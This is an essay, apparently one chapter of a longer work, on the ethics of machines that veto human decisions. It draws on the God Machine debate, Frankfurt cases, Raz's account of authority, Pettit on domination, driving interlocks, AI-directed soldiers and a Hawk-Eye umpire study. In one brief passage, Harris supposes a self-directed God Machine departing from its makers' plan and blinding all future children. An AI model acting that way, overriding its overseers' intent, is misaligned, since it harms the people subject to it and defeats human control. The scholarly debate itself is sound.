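The God Machine's most persistent critic is the British philosopher John Harris. He made his main objection before the machine was proposed, in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), which argues against using drugs and other biomedical means to make people behave better. Harris takes a phrase from John Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God describes the human race as "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". He argues that without the freedom to fall, doing good is not a choice, and "there is no virtue in doing what you must".

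Harris's last remark can mean two things. A person who keeps a promise because a device has taken over their will deserves no credit for it. Another person might keep a promise because they gave their word, unaware that a device would otherwise have forced them to keep it. They also do what they must, but not because they must. Frankfurt's "only because" separates the two cases, and Harris's remark is convincing only about the first.

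Harris has since said that his concern is liberty, not praise. In his book *How to Be Good*, he compares having the mechanism in your brain to being in a room that you don't know is locked, where you are not free to leave. Persson and Savulescu agree, but they say that if you decide to stay, you stay freely, because you weigh the same considerations as you would if the door were open. They add a case where you could get up and check the door but don't bother, because you want to stay. It would be odd if whether you stayed freely depended on a lock that you freely chose not to test.

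The example comes from John Locke, who held in 1689 that the man stays in the room voluntarily even though he is not at liberty to go. Much of the dispute disappears once "staying freely", which describes how the man came to act, is distinguished from "free to leave", which describes his options. A veto that is never used removes an option without affecting how the person came to act.

Losing an option can still be serious. In *Moral Blindness*, Harris (2016) imagines three cases: someone has secretly cancelled your passport, the God Machine has swapped a dying patient's hoarded painkillers for sugar pills, and the God Machine has erased Harris's own knowledge of Italian while he slept. He thinks it absurd to say that these people lose nothing until they try to travel, end their lives or speak Italian. He is right, and Persson and Savulescu do not need to deny it. In a second reply, *Enharrisment*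 (2016), they say outright that the God Machine undermines freedom.

But Harris's examples all involve options worth having. Losing the ability to travel matters because travel is valuable, which does not show that losing the ability to torture someone matters. Persson and Savulescu call the possible value of that freedom "vanishingly small" beside the harm to the victim. In the passport and painkiller examples, people are also left relying on something false. This is a separate wrong, which a veto announced in advance avoids.

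*Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* draws a stronger argument from Harris's work, that people are responsible only if their choices make a difference to the world. Under the God Machine there are no murders whatever anyone decides, so a decision not to kill changes nothing. The paper questions whether responsibility requires this. It may be enough that a person controls whether they restrain themselves or the machine restrains them. The paper also points out that prisons already take away people's freedom to commit crimes, sometimes only because those people are likely to offend again. If Harris accepts prisons, he has to explain why the machine is worse.

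### Duty, learning, slavery and review

Harris also argues that his opponents, who deny that responsibility requires alternatives, must give up the principle that "ought implies can", which means that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. In his view, the principle holds only if determinism (the view that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens) is false, and if determinism is false, responsibility requires alternatives.

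Persson and Savulescu reply that Harris elsewhere thinks freedom is probably compatible with determinism, which conflicts with his first step. Their simpler answer is that a person who ought to stay in the locked room can stay. The principle requires that people be able to do their duty, not that they be able to neglect it. Blame is a harder case, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, because someone who is to blame for robbing a bank ought not to have robbed it, and so must have been able to refrain. But a veto that stops only wrong acts leaves everyone able to refrain from them.

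Harris also complains that nobody could learn from moral mistakes. Persson and Savulescu answer that people could still learn from lesser wrongs, such as tax evasion, and that no lesson is worth a tortured child. They quote Ivan Karamazov, a character in Dostoevsky's novel, who asks why anyone should know good and evil "when it costs so much". Their answer is reasonable but incomplete, because someone whose mind the machine has changed learns nothing from having nearly committed a murder. A visible veto leaves more room to learn, as with the Philadelphia software, which at least showed doctors what was wrong with the order.

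Harris compares submitting to the machine to selling oneself into slavery. Persson and Savulescu instead compare the machine to the law, which restricts everyone a little and leaves them free in most of what they do. Their comparison treats freedom as depending on how many options a person has. Sparrow, in *Better Living Through Chemistry*, objects that people subject to such a power are unfree, however rarely it intervenes.

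Harris also asks who would regulate or review the machine. Persson and Savulescu suggest an elected assembly, which could add borderline acts to the blocked list if they became common. Some acts, such as killing innocent people, would always be blocked and others always allowed, and the machine would stop the assembly from changing either list. This only partly meets the objection, because the assembly would itself be subject to a veto, and nobody could correct a mistake in the permanent lists. Harris adds that a machine able to make such judgements would have to think for itself, and might not keep to its makers' plan. For example, it might conclude that the pleasures of sight lead people into temptation, and arrange for all future children to be born blind.

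By the end of the exchange, Persson and Savulescu concede that the machine is not a form of moral enhancement, because it does not strengthen anyone's wish to do right. They also concede that it restricts people more than the law does, since people can break a law and risk the punishment but cannot do what the machine blocks. In this respect, a soft veto is closer to the law and a hard veto is closer to the machine. Since the machine makes people less free, only the harm it prevents can justify it. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* quotes the original 2012 paper's claim that the absence of victims would outweigh any loss. In terms of the earlier formula, Persson and Savulescu accept that *v*, the value of deciding for oneself, may be above zero, but argue that *L* is far larger when the unsafe action is a murder.

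### Changing a decision and blocking an action

The God Machine works on the mind, while the systems already in use work on what people do. *Moral Bio-Enhancement, Freedom, Value, And The Parity Principle* explains the difference using Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange*. Alex, a violent young man, undergoes aversion therapy that takes away his freedom of action by making him too sick to carry out an attack whenever he begins to intend one. The paper contrasts this with an imaginary therapy that would take away his freedom of choice by changing his feelings so that he never decides to attack anyone.

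A flight limit takes away only freedom of action. The pilot can still think the limit is wrong and tell the airline so after landing. The God Machine removes both the act and the disagreement. Someone whose plan it had erased could not complain, because they would not remember the plan.

Vihvelin, in *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities*, classifies interventions by what triggers them. Some respond when a person begins to make the unwanted choice or to act on it. A locked door, for example, stops only someone who tries to leave. Others respond to an earlier sign, such as Jones's twitch, and prevent the person from even beginning to choose. Vihvelin argues that the first kind can take away freedom of action but never freedom of will, because it does nothing until the person begins the unwanted choice or action, and whether they begin is up to them.

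Flight limits and prescription blocks work like a locked door, stopping a person from carrying out a decision but not from making it. The pilot still has to move the stick, and the doctor still has to enter the order. Real vetoes are therefore easier to reconcile with responsibility than the God Machine is. Frankfurt's critics object that he never described a responsible person who could not have decided otherwise. A pilot under a flight limit can decide otherwise, so even someone who accepts the principle of alternate possibilities can hold the pilot responsible for the decision.

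Vihvelin also denies that Black takes away Jones's ability to choose while Black stays idle. She imagines that Black can foresee each evening's coin toss, and tampers with the coin in the morning only if it would otherwise land tails. The coin will never land tails, but on the days when Black leaves it alone, it is an ordinary fair coin and could have landed either way. If she is right, Persson and Savulescu concede too much, since people under an idle God Machine would still be able to choose wrongly, although they never would. The argument does not extend to a flight limit, which removes options because, like a lock, it is always in place.

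The closest everyday case is a driving-school car with dual controls, an example the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Sally steers to the right. Her instructor is content with this but would have turned the car to the right if she had begun to steer elsewhere. Fischer and Ravizza say Sally has guidance control, because her steering makes the car go right, but lacks regulative control, the power to make it go somewhere else. They hold that guidance control is enough for responsibility. A pilot under a flight limit usually has both kinds of control, because the limit rules out only a few extreme manoeuvres.

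### A veto that the operator knows about

Jones has never heard of Black, but pilots learn about flight limits in training, and doctors soon find out which orders the software will stop. A veto that the operator knows about can play a part in a decision even if it never blocks anything.

Knowing that an AI system will veto an option need not make a person's decision less free. *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* cites Aristotle's view that people choose among the things they believe to be in their power. A doctor who knows that the software will block one antibiotic can use that knowledge to go straight to another, just as a driver who hears that a road is closed takes a different one.

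A veto is more worrying when people change their decisions to avoid it. Frankfurt describes a man who decides to do something, then receives a terrible threat demanding that he do it. If he panics and acts out of fear alone, his own decision plays no part, and he is not responsible for the act. If the threat would have moved him but he acts for his original reasons, he is as responsible as he would have been without it. Suppose two doctors leave out the antibiotic. One is worried about bleeding. The other thinks the patient needs the drug, but expects a block and cannot face another call to the pharmacy. Only the first has acted on their own view of what the patient needs, but the records will look the same. Frankfurt admits that it would be very hard to tell such cases apart, and that a person may act from both motives at once.

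*Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment* raises the related problem that, under the machine, nobody seems able to justify praising themselves or anyone else for abstaining from a grossly immoral act. A man who has never killed anyone may have been stopped by the machine. Real systems can reduce this uncertainty by showing when they act and keeping a log. An empty log shows that the operator never attempted a blocked action, but not whether they held back out of good judgement or because an attempt would have been pointless. Experiments would be needed to find out how often people hold back for the second reason.

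### A veto that is wrong

Persson and Savulescu stipulate that the God Machine blocks only atrocities. Real systems also block things that people ought to do, as the Philadelphia software sometimes did. In those cases the defence of the machine fails, because there is no victim whose rescue could make up for the lost freedom. Persson and Savulescu's claim that a right to autonomy does not include a right to commit atrocities does not justify stopping a doctor from giving a patient a necessary drug.

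A wrongful veto also takes away a person's freedom to do right, whereas Harris feared that people would lose the freedom to do wrong. When software blocks a doctor's correct order for a drug and the doctor cannot override it, the doctor no longer has a duty to give the drug, if ought implies can, however badly the patient needs it. The doctor may still have a duty to protest or to look for another treatment.

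Sparrow thinks that we can learn little from the God Machine about more ordinary technologies. He is largely right about when a veto is justified, since the case for the machine's veto depends almost entirely on its perfect accuracy and the horror of the acts it prevents. The point about responsibility applies better to ordinary technologies. If the veto was never used and did not influence the operator, its accuracy does not affect whether the operator deserves credit for choosing well.

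The table shows which freedoms remain under a hard veto that blocks actions and leaves decisions alone.

| Freedom | Idle veto | Correct block | Wrongful block |
|---|---|---|---|
| To decide for one's own reasons | Kept, though knowing about the veto may affect the decision | Kept | Kept |
| To do what one has decided to do | Kept | Lost | Lost |
| To do what the veto forbids | Lost | Lost | Lost |
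| To do what is right | Kept, unless the veto forbids it | Kept | Lost for the blocked action |

An active God Machine would also take away the freedom in the top row, which is a good reason to find it more disturbing than a cockpit limit that stops as many acts.

In the simulator, the system blocked drivers only when they were making a mistake, so they kept the freedom to decide and the freedom to do what was right. A veto takes little freedom from people when it stops something they would have rejected if they had known what the machine detected, but it takes much more from a doctor who has read the warning, knows the patient and still disagrees.

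## Whether a machine can have legitimate authority over a person

A doctor who disagrees with a block may still have good reason to comply with it. People often follow rules they think are mistaken in the case at hand because they accept that someone had the right to make them. Philosophers call that right legitimate authority, and the legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known account of when anyone has it. In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Raz asks how a person could be justified in subjecting their will to someone else's, and answers that an authority has to be useful to the people under it.

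### Raz's test

Raz's main condition is the normal justification thesis, which holds that an authority is legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by deciding for themselves what to do. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, gives the example of a yacht club whose board bans inflatable toys from the marina. The members want the marina to run well, and the board knows more than they do about how to achieve that, so they serve their own purpose best by following its rules.

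The board should base its rules on reasons its members already have, such as safety. Once it makes a rule, the rule replaces those reasons, and the members stop weighing them. Placani compares this to a court's judgment, which ends the argument between the parties. A member who reconsidered the ban every weekend would get little benefit from having a board.

A reliable machine seems to pass this test. The Philadelphia doctors wanted to avoid dangerous bleeding without leaving infections untreated. If doctors who always give way to a block harm fewer patients than doctors who judge each block for themselves, giving way serves the doctors' own purpose better. This is nearly the same comparison as in the earlier formula for choosing between a hard veto and a warning, so Raz's main condition favours giving way in roughly the cases where the formula favours a hard veto.

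Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, quotes Raz comparing obedience to the use of technical devices, since in both cases people use their own judgement to decide what to rely on. A machine may not even need to provide reasons for its decisions. Cyr (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority*, considers the argument that people who treat something as an authority shouldn't have to check its reasons.

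But a machine can have legitimate authority over one person and not over another. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz allows that an expert pharmacologist may not be subject to the government's authority on drug safety. The Philadelphia rule could therefore have had authority over a tired junior doctor but not over a specialist who had arranged daily blood tests, yet the software blocked both. The hospital could reply that it couldn't tell them apart when the order came in. That is a reason to build the block, but it doesn't give the specialist a reason to agree with it.

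Authority in Raz's sense is different from the power to block. Kirby explains that a legitimate directive creates a duty by itself, apart from any penalty. A hard veto stops people whether or not they have a duty to comply, so its authority matters most when they could get around it. Doctors who enter false data to avoid a block are breaking a duty if the hospital's rule has authority. Otherwise, they may still be acting badly, but not because they disobeyed. A de facto veto that works through fear of a lawsuit creates no such duty.

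Trained systems have more difficulty meeting the requirement that directives rest on the reasons people already have. Cyr lists several ways an automated decision can depart from those reasons: developers may encode the wrong rule, use biased data, optimise for the wrong thing or mistake a coincidence for a cause. In Kirby's version of the requirement, the authority must itself try to weigh the relevant reasons. A hospital committee can do that for a rule about warfarin, but a model that flags orders because they resemble past orders that ended badly may predict well without anyone having weighed those reasons. Its predictions might be enough for a doctor who cares only about results, until the hospital starts treating a different kind of patient and the pattern no longer holds.

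*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) asks a similar question about belief, namely whether the output of a highly reliable AI should replace a person's own evidence. Lange argues that it should count as one contribution among others, because AI systems are opaque, their authority reinforces itself and they give few signs when they are wrong. He seems to be warning against something like a hard veto, which gives the doctor's evidence no weight. But a person can comply with a rule without agreeing with it, as a yacht club member does when he keeps to a ban he thinks is silly. So Lange's argument is a good reason not to tell doctors to believe the machine, but a weaker reason not to require them to comply with it.

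### Matters that people should decide for themselves

Raz also sets an independence condition, which reliability cannot satisfy, because on some matters it is more important to decide for oneself than to decide correctly. For example, software that predicted happy marriages better than couples do would not gain the authority to veto a wedding. Kirby traces this condition to Raz's view that people partly create their own lives through the projects and relationships they choose.

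Inflatable toys are at the other extreme, at least for members who don't care about them. Drug interactions are closer to the toys than to the wedding, because few doctors define themselves by their choice of antibiotic and the patient bears the consequences. The patient may have more at stake, because how much risk of bleeding to accept for a better chance against an infection depends partly on which outcome the patient fears more. The Philadelphia rule applied regardless of the patient's preference. A veto can therefore meet the independence condition for the operator but fail it for the affected person.

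The independence condition concerns the same thing as *v*, the value of deciding for oneself, which the previous formula counted as a loss. Placani doubts that people can always compare this value with the value of getting the decision right. If the two share no common scale, people cannot tell whether the condition holds. Yet Raz also says that people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate. They may only act as if it were, which is weaker than believing that it is. Kirby adds that Raz's writings conflict on whether people need to believe this at all.

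A hospital can log every decision the system blocks and publish how often the system was wrong, which few hospitals do for their senior doctors. But Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that an accuracy record is not enough, because reasonably competent members of a community must be able to tell that whoever governs them does so by proper procedures and with proper authority. This is hard with AI systems because companies often keep them secret, they have too many parts for any one person to understand, and even experts cannot follow how a trained model reaches its results. A good record may show doctors that following the system leads to good results, but it doesn't show who chose the system's aims or whether that person had the right to choose them.

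### A directive that nobody stands behind

None of Raz's conditions requires an authority to be able to answer for its directives. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, give a reason to add such a condition. They start from the philosopher Robert Brandom's view that to assert something is to commit to defending it with reasons and acting accordingly. On this view, a two-year-old who says that the house is on fire but makes no move to leave has not really asserted it. Most philosophers agree that machines cannot be morally responsible for what they do. Sparrow and Flenady conclude that machines cannot assert anything, and that a machine's output justifies a belief or an action only if some person accepts responsibility for it.

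A machine's output can be evidence even if nobody takes responsibility for it. A smoke alarm asserts nothing, but it gives anyone who hears it a reason to leave the building, whether or not the landlord accepts responsibility for it. The lack of a responsible person is a stronger objection to a machine's authority. A flag that usually goes with bleeding gives a doctor a reason to be careful, but a directive is supposed to give the doctor a duty, and it is hard to see how a duty could come from something that nobody takes responsibility for.

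*Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) leaves open whether authority requires the capacity for moral responsibility. It points out that people may treat an AI system as having authority over them whatever philosophers conclude.

A hospital can give a machine's directives the authority the machine lacks by adopting them as its own. This is easy with a single rule about two drugs. With a trained model, the hospital adopts thousands of decisions before seeing them, and it takes real responsibility for them only if someone at the hospital will review a disputed block and either defend or withdraw it.

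Raz replies to other critics who say that political authority needs a special bond with the people it governs, such as their consent or a shared community. Most AI vetoes are not political, but the objection applies to some of them. A doctor who helped write the hospital's rules has a relationship with the hospital that a chatbot's user does not have with its developer.

### Being subject to a power that stays idle

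The philosopher Philip Pettit cares more about what others are able to do to people than about how well people act. In *Republicanism* (1997), he describes freedom as non-domination. His standard example is a slave whose kind master never interferes. The slave does as they like all day, but only for as long as the master permits it, so Pettit says the slave is unfree. Sparrow's complaint that people are unfree under the God Machine, however rarely it acts, comes from the same tradition.

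Applied to a veto, Pettit's argument has these steps:

1. Whoever holds a veto can interfere with the operator's choices.
2. The operator has no control over how the holder uses that power.
3. A person is unfree in a choice if someone else has uncontrolled power to interfere with it, even if they never use the power.
4. The operator is therefore unfree in those choices, even while the veto is idle.

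A hard veto clearly gives someone the power to interfere with a choice, and so does a soft veto, because making a choice harder also interferes with it. It is less obvious who holds that power. Pettit says only an agent can dominate, though the agent may be a group such as a company. A fixed rule is not an agent, so if anyone dominated the Philadelphia doctors, it was the hospital.

In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) takes the same view of fixed rules but thinks that some AI systems hold power themselves. By his test, a system very likely has power over someone if it can substantially affect them, could do otherwise and is not under another agent's effective control. He counts chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude as fairly clear cases. That seems doubtful, because a developer can retrain or withdraw a model even though it does not choose each refusal, much as a parliament can repeal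 a law without having foreseen every case. If nobody could correct the model, its users would be worse off, whether or not the model counted as an agent.

AI can also let one rule-setter govern far more people. Lazar's example is software that estimates which defendants will reoffend. By choosing what counts as fair, the chief executive of the company that makes it can affect bail decisions across many parts of the United States, which previously required legislation or court rulings. A hospital's block affects only its own doctors, whereas a chatbot developer can use a single update to change what millions of users get help with.

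The operator's freedom depends mainly on whether the power is controlled. Publishing the rules helps people foresee interference but does not control the power. A right of appeal helps if someone independent hears the appeal in time. The Philadelphia doctors had only a limited form of appeal, a call to the hospital's own pharmacy, which did little for doctors who never called. Giving people a say in the rules comes closest to what Pettit wants, because it lets them change the power rather than only complain about its use. The doctors may have had some say through hospital committees. The patients, who bore the risk, relied on an ethics board to end the trial.

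Lazar argues that even when power is used well, it must be held by those entitled to it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, contact-tracing apps worked properly on most phones only through a system that Apple and Google had built. The companies chose a design that protected privacy but could not feed into health workers' own tracing, in effect vetoing a design that some governments wanted. Lazar says the companies may have struck the right balance, but the decision belonged to the public health authorities of democratic countries.

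*Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (Mei and Broyde, 2025) argues that communities should be able to consent to such systems, contest them or refuse them, and that individuals should have a right to resist systems that intrude on conscience. A hard veto makes that right difficult to exercise because nobody can disobey it. Whoever sets its rules would have to provide another way to resist, such as letting people stop using the system.

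The most disputed step is the claim that a power never used still makes people unfree. Lazar defines freedom as protection from wrongful interference and the risk of it, whereas Pettit wants to remove the possibility. A slave whose kind master will almost certainly never interfere therefore loses little freedom by Lazar's definition but a great deal by Pettit's. Pettit's defenders can reply that the slave still has to keep the master in a good mood. Operators don't have that burden when the veto follows a fixed rule, as in a flight computer, but they do if a manager can change the rule overnight, because they then have to stay on good terms with the manager.

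Frankfurt's defence of responsibility is compatible with all this. Responsibility depends on how a decision came about rather than on who could have stopped it, which is what matters for non-domination, so Jones can deserve credit for his decision and still be at Black's mercy. Suppose two airlines install the same flight limit and no pilot ever reaches it. The first agreed the limit with its pilots and a regulator, while the second can change it at any time without telling anyone. Pilots at both airlines deserve the same credit for flying well, but those at the second are less free.

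### Vetoes that people ask for and vetoes imposed on them

Sometimes the operator and the rule-setter are the same person. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. A "Ulysses contract" is a similar arrangement, such as a psychiatric patient instructing doctors to treat them in a future crisis even if they refuse at the time. A driver who installs an alcohol interlock, a breath tester that stops the engine from starting, uses a machine for the same purpose.

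A driver who agrees to an ignition interlock while sober may still want to start the car when drunk. The sober choice should take priority, because the driver foresaw this disagreement while able to think clearly. But it should not bind the driver forever. People also change their minds for good reasons, and an agreement they could not cancel would leave them subject to a decision they no longer accept. A sensible interlock agreement would let the driver cancel with a day's notice, which is long enough to sober up.

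Consent does less to justify a machine's authority in other cases. Kirby explains that for Raz, consent can at most make the difference for an authority that almost passes his test. An interlock that keeps blocking a sober driver who has used mouthwash does not gain authority because the driver agreed to it. For Pettit, agreeing to have a master does not make a person free. A delivery driver who accepts an interlock as a condition of the job has accepted the employer's veto rather than chosen their own.

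Most vetoes need a different justification because the operator never asked for them. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use force against competent adults only to prevent harm to others, which rules out paternalism, or blocking someone for their own good. He made an exception for a person about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn them, anyone may pull them back, since they do not want to fall into the river. Blocking a lane change is much the same when the driver has not seen the car behind. But Mill thought that people should be free to take a risk they know about when the danger is uncertain, and most of the dangers machines detect are uncertain.

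A block can be both protective and paternalistic. Mill could accept the Philadelphia software's block because it protected patients from their doctors' mistakes, but it was paternalistic towards any patient who understood the risk of bleeding and wanted both drugs anyway. General-purpose AI could extend paternalism much further. *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks when an AI system may resist what a person says they want for the sake of their long-term flourishing, and who has the standing to define flourishing. There is an agreed measure of harm for drug interactions but nothing comparable for a good life, so a rule-setter who vetoes choices for the sake of flourishing is likely to fail Raz's independence condition, even with excellent predictions.

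Road safety rules are easier to defend, because bad driving kills other people. The EU's General Safety Regulation of 2019 requires intelligent speed assistance, which reads the speed limit from road signs or digital maps and alerts a driver who exceeds it. Manufacturers may choose a sound, a vibration, a pedal that pushes back or a function that slows the car. The requirement has applied to new models since July 2022 and to all new cars since July 2024. Many cars use trained image recognition to read the signs, but they apply the ordinary speed limit.

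The regulation rules out a hard veto. Drivers must be able to exceed the speed limit, and they can switch the system off, though it comes back on each time the car starts. A sound is only a warning, while a pedal that pushes back is a mild soft veto. Elected bodies passed the regulation and anyone can read it, so the power is about as well controlled as power over drivers gets. Because drivers can override the system, a misread sign does little harm, but a driver who speeds on purpose can override it just as easily. The regulation also requires carmakers to provide for the fitting of alcohol interlocks, but does not require anyone to fit one.

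The United States has chosen a stronger measure but has not yet put it into effect. The Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021 directs the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to require technology in new cars that detects an impaired driver and prevents or limits driving. The detection must be passive, so the driver does not have to blow into anything. NHTSA asked for comments in January 2024 but missed the November 2024 deadline for a final rule. Carmakers will have at least two years to comply after a rule is issued, and in late 2026 they still do not have to fit the technology.

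Protecting other people is a strong reason for such a rule, but a veto works badly when few of the people it checks are dangerous, and impaired drivers are a small minority. If the technology wrongly flagged one sober trip in a thousand, it would obstruct 100,000 of every 100 million, including some to hospital. The Act gives nobody the power to stop a car remotely, though opponents in Congress call the technology a "kill switch" and fear that officials will use it to stop cars. Pettit would still ask whether a manufacturer or an agency could add that power through a software update, and who could prevent them.

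### Soldiers who take direction from an AI

Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, expect AI in war to direct what soldiers do, not just block their decisions. The military analyst Paul Scharre had compared teams in which people direct machines to the centaur, which has a human head and a horse's body. Sparrow and Henschke think many teams will be more like the minotaur, which has a bull's head and a human body. In these teams, the AI would choose the targets and set the goals, and people would do the physical work.

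One argument is that AI has advanced faster at planning and calculation than robots have at moving through mud, clearing buildings or loading guns. Where that is true, officers are easier to replace than infantry. Civilian work already follows this pattern in Amazon's warehouses, where algorithms decide what to fetch and where to store it, and people do the fetching. As battles speed up, forces that wait for human decisions will lose to forces that don't, and commanders who want to keep their own troops alive will also have a moral reason to hand decisions to AI.

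An AI system could come to command soldiers without any army announcing the change. Sparrow and Henschke discuss a US Army headset programme whose developers wanted AI to detect targets and assist on the battlefield. Formally, the AI would only advise, but it would draw on drones and sensors that the soldier cannot see, and a soldier who ignored it could get the whole squad killed. They expect the advice to have the force of orders, which would make it a de facto veto on any other action the soldier might take.

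The prediction depends on robots remaining unable to do physical tasks such as clearing buildings. If they learn to do them, armies will have less reason to put soldiers under an AI's direction and more reason to keep them out of the fighting. The prediction also depends on how well AI commanders perform in conditions that no simulation included. Sparrow and Henschke acknowledge that an AI general was not yet feasible when they wrote, because military simulations did not represent terrain and weapons accurately enough.

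Sparrow and Henschke draw their ethical worries from Kant and Pettit. Kant held that people must never treat one another merely as means, and it is hard to see how a machine could show soldiers the respect this requires. In Pettit's terms, a machine's power over soldiers looks arbitrary because the machine cannot take part in giving and asking for reasons. Sparrow and Henschke do not think either objection is decisive. Human officers also send people to their deaths for larger purposes, and soldiers consent to this when they enlist.

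The comparison with officers is weaker than it looks. Soldiers who enlist accept a chain of command in which a superior can explain an order and courts can try a superior for giving a criminal one. Those controls would apply to an AI only if an officer understood its directions well enough to defend them. Sparrow and Henschke hope that human officers would command any AI squad leader, but such an AI is worth having because it is fast, and that speed leaves the officer little time to command it.

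They also feel that putting people under the authority of machines expresses the idea that machines matter more than people. They admit that this intuition needs clearer grounds and has an awkward consequence. Anyone who thinks it wrong for a machine to tell people what to do will find it hard to accept a machine that kills people.

Scharre replied to Sparrow in the US Army War College's *AI* (2023), a podcast discussion. He found the minotaur a compelling image and conceded that, although teams of people and computers once played better chess than either did alone, chess programs are now so strong that the human just gets in the way. But he did not think the outcome Sparrow described was inevitable. He argued that societies choose how to use a technology, as China and the United States have made different choices about facial recognition, and that they can reserve some tasks for people even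 when machines would do them better. He also said that armed forces had been slow to adopt AI, which he estimated at about 1% of the US defence budget, and that many officers do not want to give up decisions about force.

Slow adoption in peacetime is weak evidence of what an army would do while losing a war. Scharre described the pressure on the 80,000 Hours podcast when he asked how a country should respond to an enemy whose machines make worse but faster decisions. A choice to keep people in charge is therefore easiest to sustain where a few seconds matter little. Sparrow's example was the decision to start a war, which he said nobody should ever take on a machine's word. The choice is harder to sustain in a firefight, where a soldier who stops to question the headset may be killed before getting an answer.

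## How advice and the prospect of being overruled change a person's judgement

A soldier who expects a headset's advice to be right, or a doctor who expects a system to block a decision, may decide differently, for better or worse, before the system does anything. A person can lose the power to decide, the feeling of being the one who decides, or the ability to decide well, without losing the others. For example, an umpire whose calls a machine can reverse has less power but may watch the ball more closely.

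### Tennis umpires under review

The best field evidence on people who know that a machine may overrule them comes from professional tennis. In March 2006 the men's tour began letting players challenge line calls. After a challenge, Hawk-Eye, a system that reconstructs the ball's path from several cameras, showed on a large screen where the ball had landed, and its result replaced the umpire's call if the two differed. *Human Responses to AI Oversight* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compares umpires' calls before and after this change. The 2025 revision covers 698 men's singles matches, 109 of them from tournaments without review.

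The researchers could tell how many of the umpires' calls were wrong, which nobody can know in most jobs. Hawk-Eye had been recording where balls landed for broadcasters before it had any power over the umpires, and its average error is 3.6 millimetres. A line call has only two possible answers, and the umpire has no relevant information that the cameras don't record. The pool of umpires and their training also stayed much the same.

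Once Hawk-Eye review began, a final decision might have been correct only because Hawk-Eye had corrected the umpire's mistake. The researchers recovered the umpires' original calls by combining the ball data with records of players' challenges, and checked the results against video of 43 matches.

Before Hawk-Eye review, umpires were wrong on 0.6% of all bounces, 14% of those within 100 millimetres of the line and 33% of those within 20 millimetres. The table shows how the umpires' own calls changed, before any correction by Hawk-Eye.

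| Where the ball landed | Change after review began |
|---|---|
| Within 100 mm of the line | Errors fell by 8%, or 1.1 percentage points |
| Up to 20 mm outside the line | Errors rose by 34%, or 8.5 points |
| Up to 20 mm inside the line | Errors fell by 4.1 points |
| Within 20 mm on either side | Umpires called 49% of balls in, up from 42.8% |

The overall improvement is the least certain of these results, because it is not statistically significant once the researchers allow for differences between points and matches. The evidence is stronger for shots during rallies, where errors fell by 17%. Errors rose by 23% on serves within 20 millimetres of the line. Umpires already knew where to look for a serve, so they could probably improve less by paying more attention.

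Almog and colleagues describe the change in the table's last row as a 12.6% increase, but they divide the 6.2-point rise by the later rate. Measured against the earlier rate, the increase is 14.5%. Umpires began calling close balls in more often, so they made fewer mistakes on balls just inside the line and more on balls just outside it. Overall, they got roughly two more calls wrong per hundred balls at this distance.

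### Why umpires preferred one mistake to the other

When an umpire wrongly calls a ball in, a successful challenge gives the challenger the point. A wrong "out" call is harder to correct because it has already stopped the rally. The umpire must decide whether the opponent could have returned the ball, then either replay the point or award it to the challenger. Either decision may make one player furious, and the crowd has just seen the mistake on the screen.

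To estimate how much umpires minded being overruled, Almog and colleagues built a model in which a correct call is worth 1 to the umpire and an uncorrected mistake is worth 0. Umpires can reduce their mistakes by concentrating harder, which takes effort, or they can change which way they lean when in doubt. The researchers estimated the burden of that effort from calls in tournaments without review. Assuming the burden was the same in tournaments with review, they worked out how bad being overruled must have felt for umpires to call as they did there.

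On a scale where a correct call is worth 1 and an ordinary mistake 0, the estimated value of being overruled on a call of "in" was about 0.1, statistically no different from an ordinary mistake. The estimate for being overruled on a call of "out" was −0.37. This widened the gap between a correct call and a wrong "out" from 1 to 1.37, which is the basis for the paper's conclusion that umpires came to care 37% more about that error. Statistical uncertainty alone means the increase could be anywhere from about 14% to 61%. The 37% figure also applies only to mistakes that players challenged, which were about 45% of wrong "out" calls. Averaged over all wrong "out" calls, the model implies an increase of about 17%.

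Embarrassment is a plausible explanation, and career worries are a weaker one, since the tour did not use Hawk-Eye to assess umpires in those years. But even an umpire who felt no embarrassment would have had a good reason to call more balls in. Review can cleanly correct a ball wrongly called in, but not one wrongly called out, so letting play continue is safer for the match. Umpires' own judgement is only part of what matters when a machine will check it. Daniel Martin, one of the researchers, says in Kellogg Insight's *AI Has Entered the Court. Is This Changing Umpires’ Calls?* (2024) that final decisions became far better with review, even though umpires made more mistakes of one kind.

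The same adjustment would be more worrying in a hospital. If doctors lean towards whichever error the software handles more smoothly, and that error is the more dangerous one, they may be harming patients. Nobody told umpires to favour "in", and the shift took more than a year to appear fully, so a short trial could easily miss a similar effect.

Less skilled umpires seem to have changed the most. Tournaments assign better umpires to later rounds, and the shift was clear in early rounds but not statistically significant from the quarter-finals on. Higher stakes could also explain the difference, but the researchers found no similar pattern when they compared more and less prestigious tournaments.

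On average, tennis umpires did not try less hard when Hawk-Eye could correct their mistakes. Almog and colleagues cite research in which inexperienced football referees did treat real-time feedback as a safety net. Public correction may have kept the tennis umpires attentive, since they would have had less reason to try if software had silently fixed their errors.

It is hard to say how far the result applies elsewhere. The study covers one sport, and its data include only seven tournaments from before review was introduced. Too few tournaments with and without review took place at the same time to compare them. A player also has to request each review, whereas a prescription block is automatic and usually private. The study has no comparison with human reviewers, so umpires might have changed their calls just as much if a panel of retired colleagues had been able to overrule them in public.

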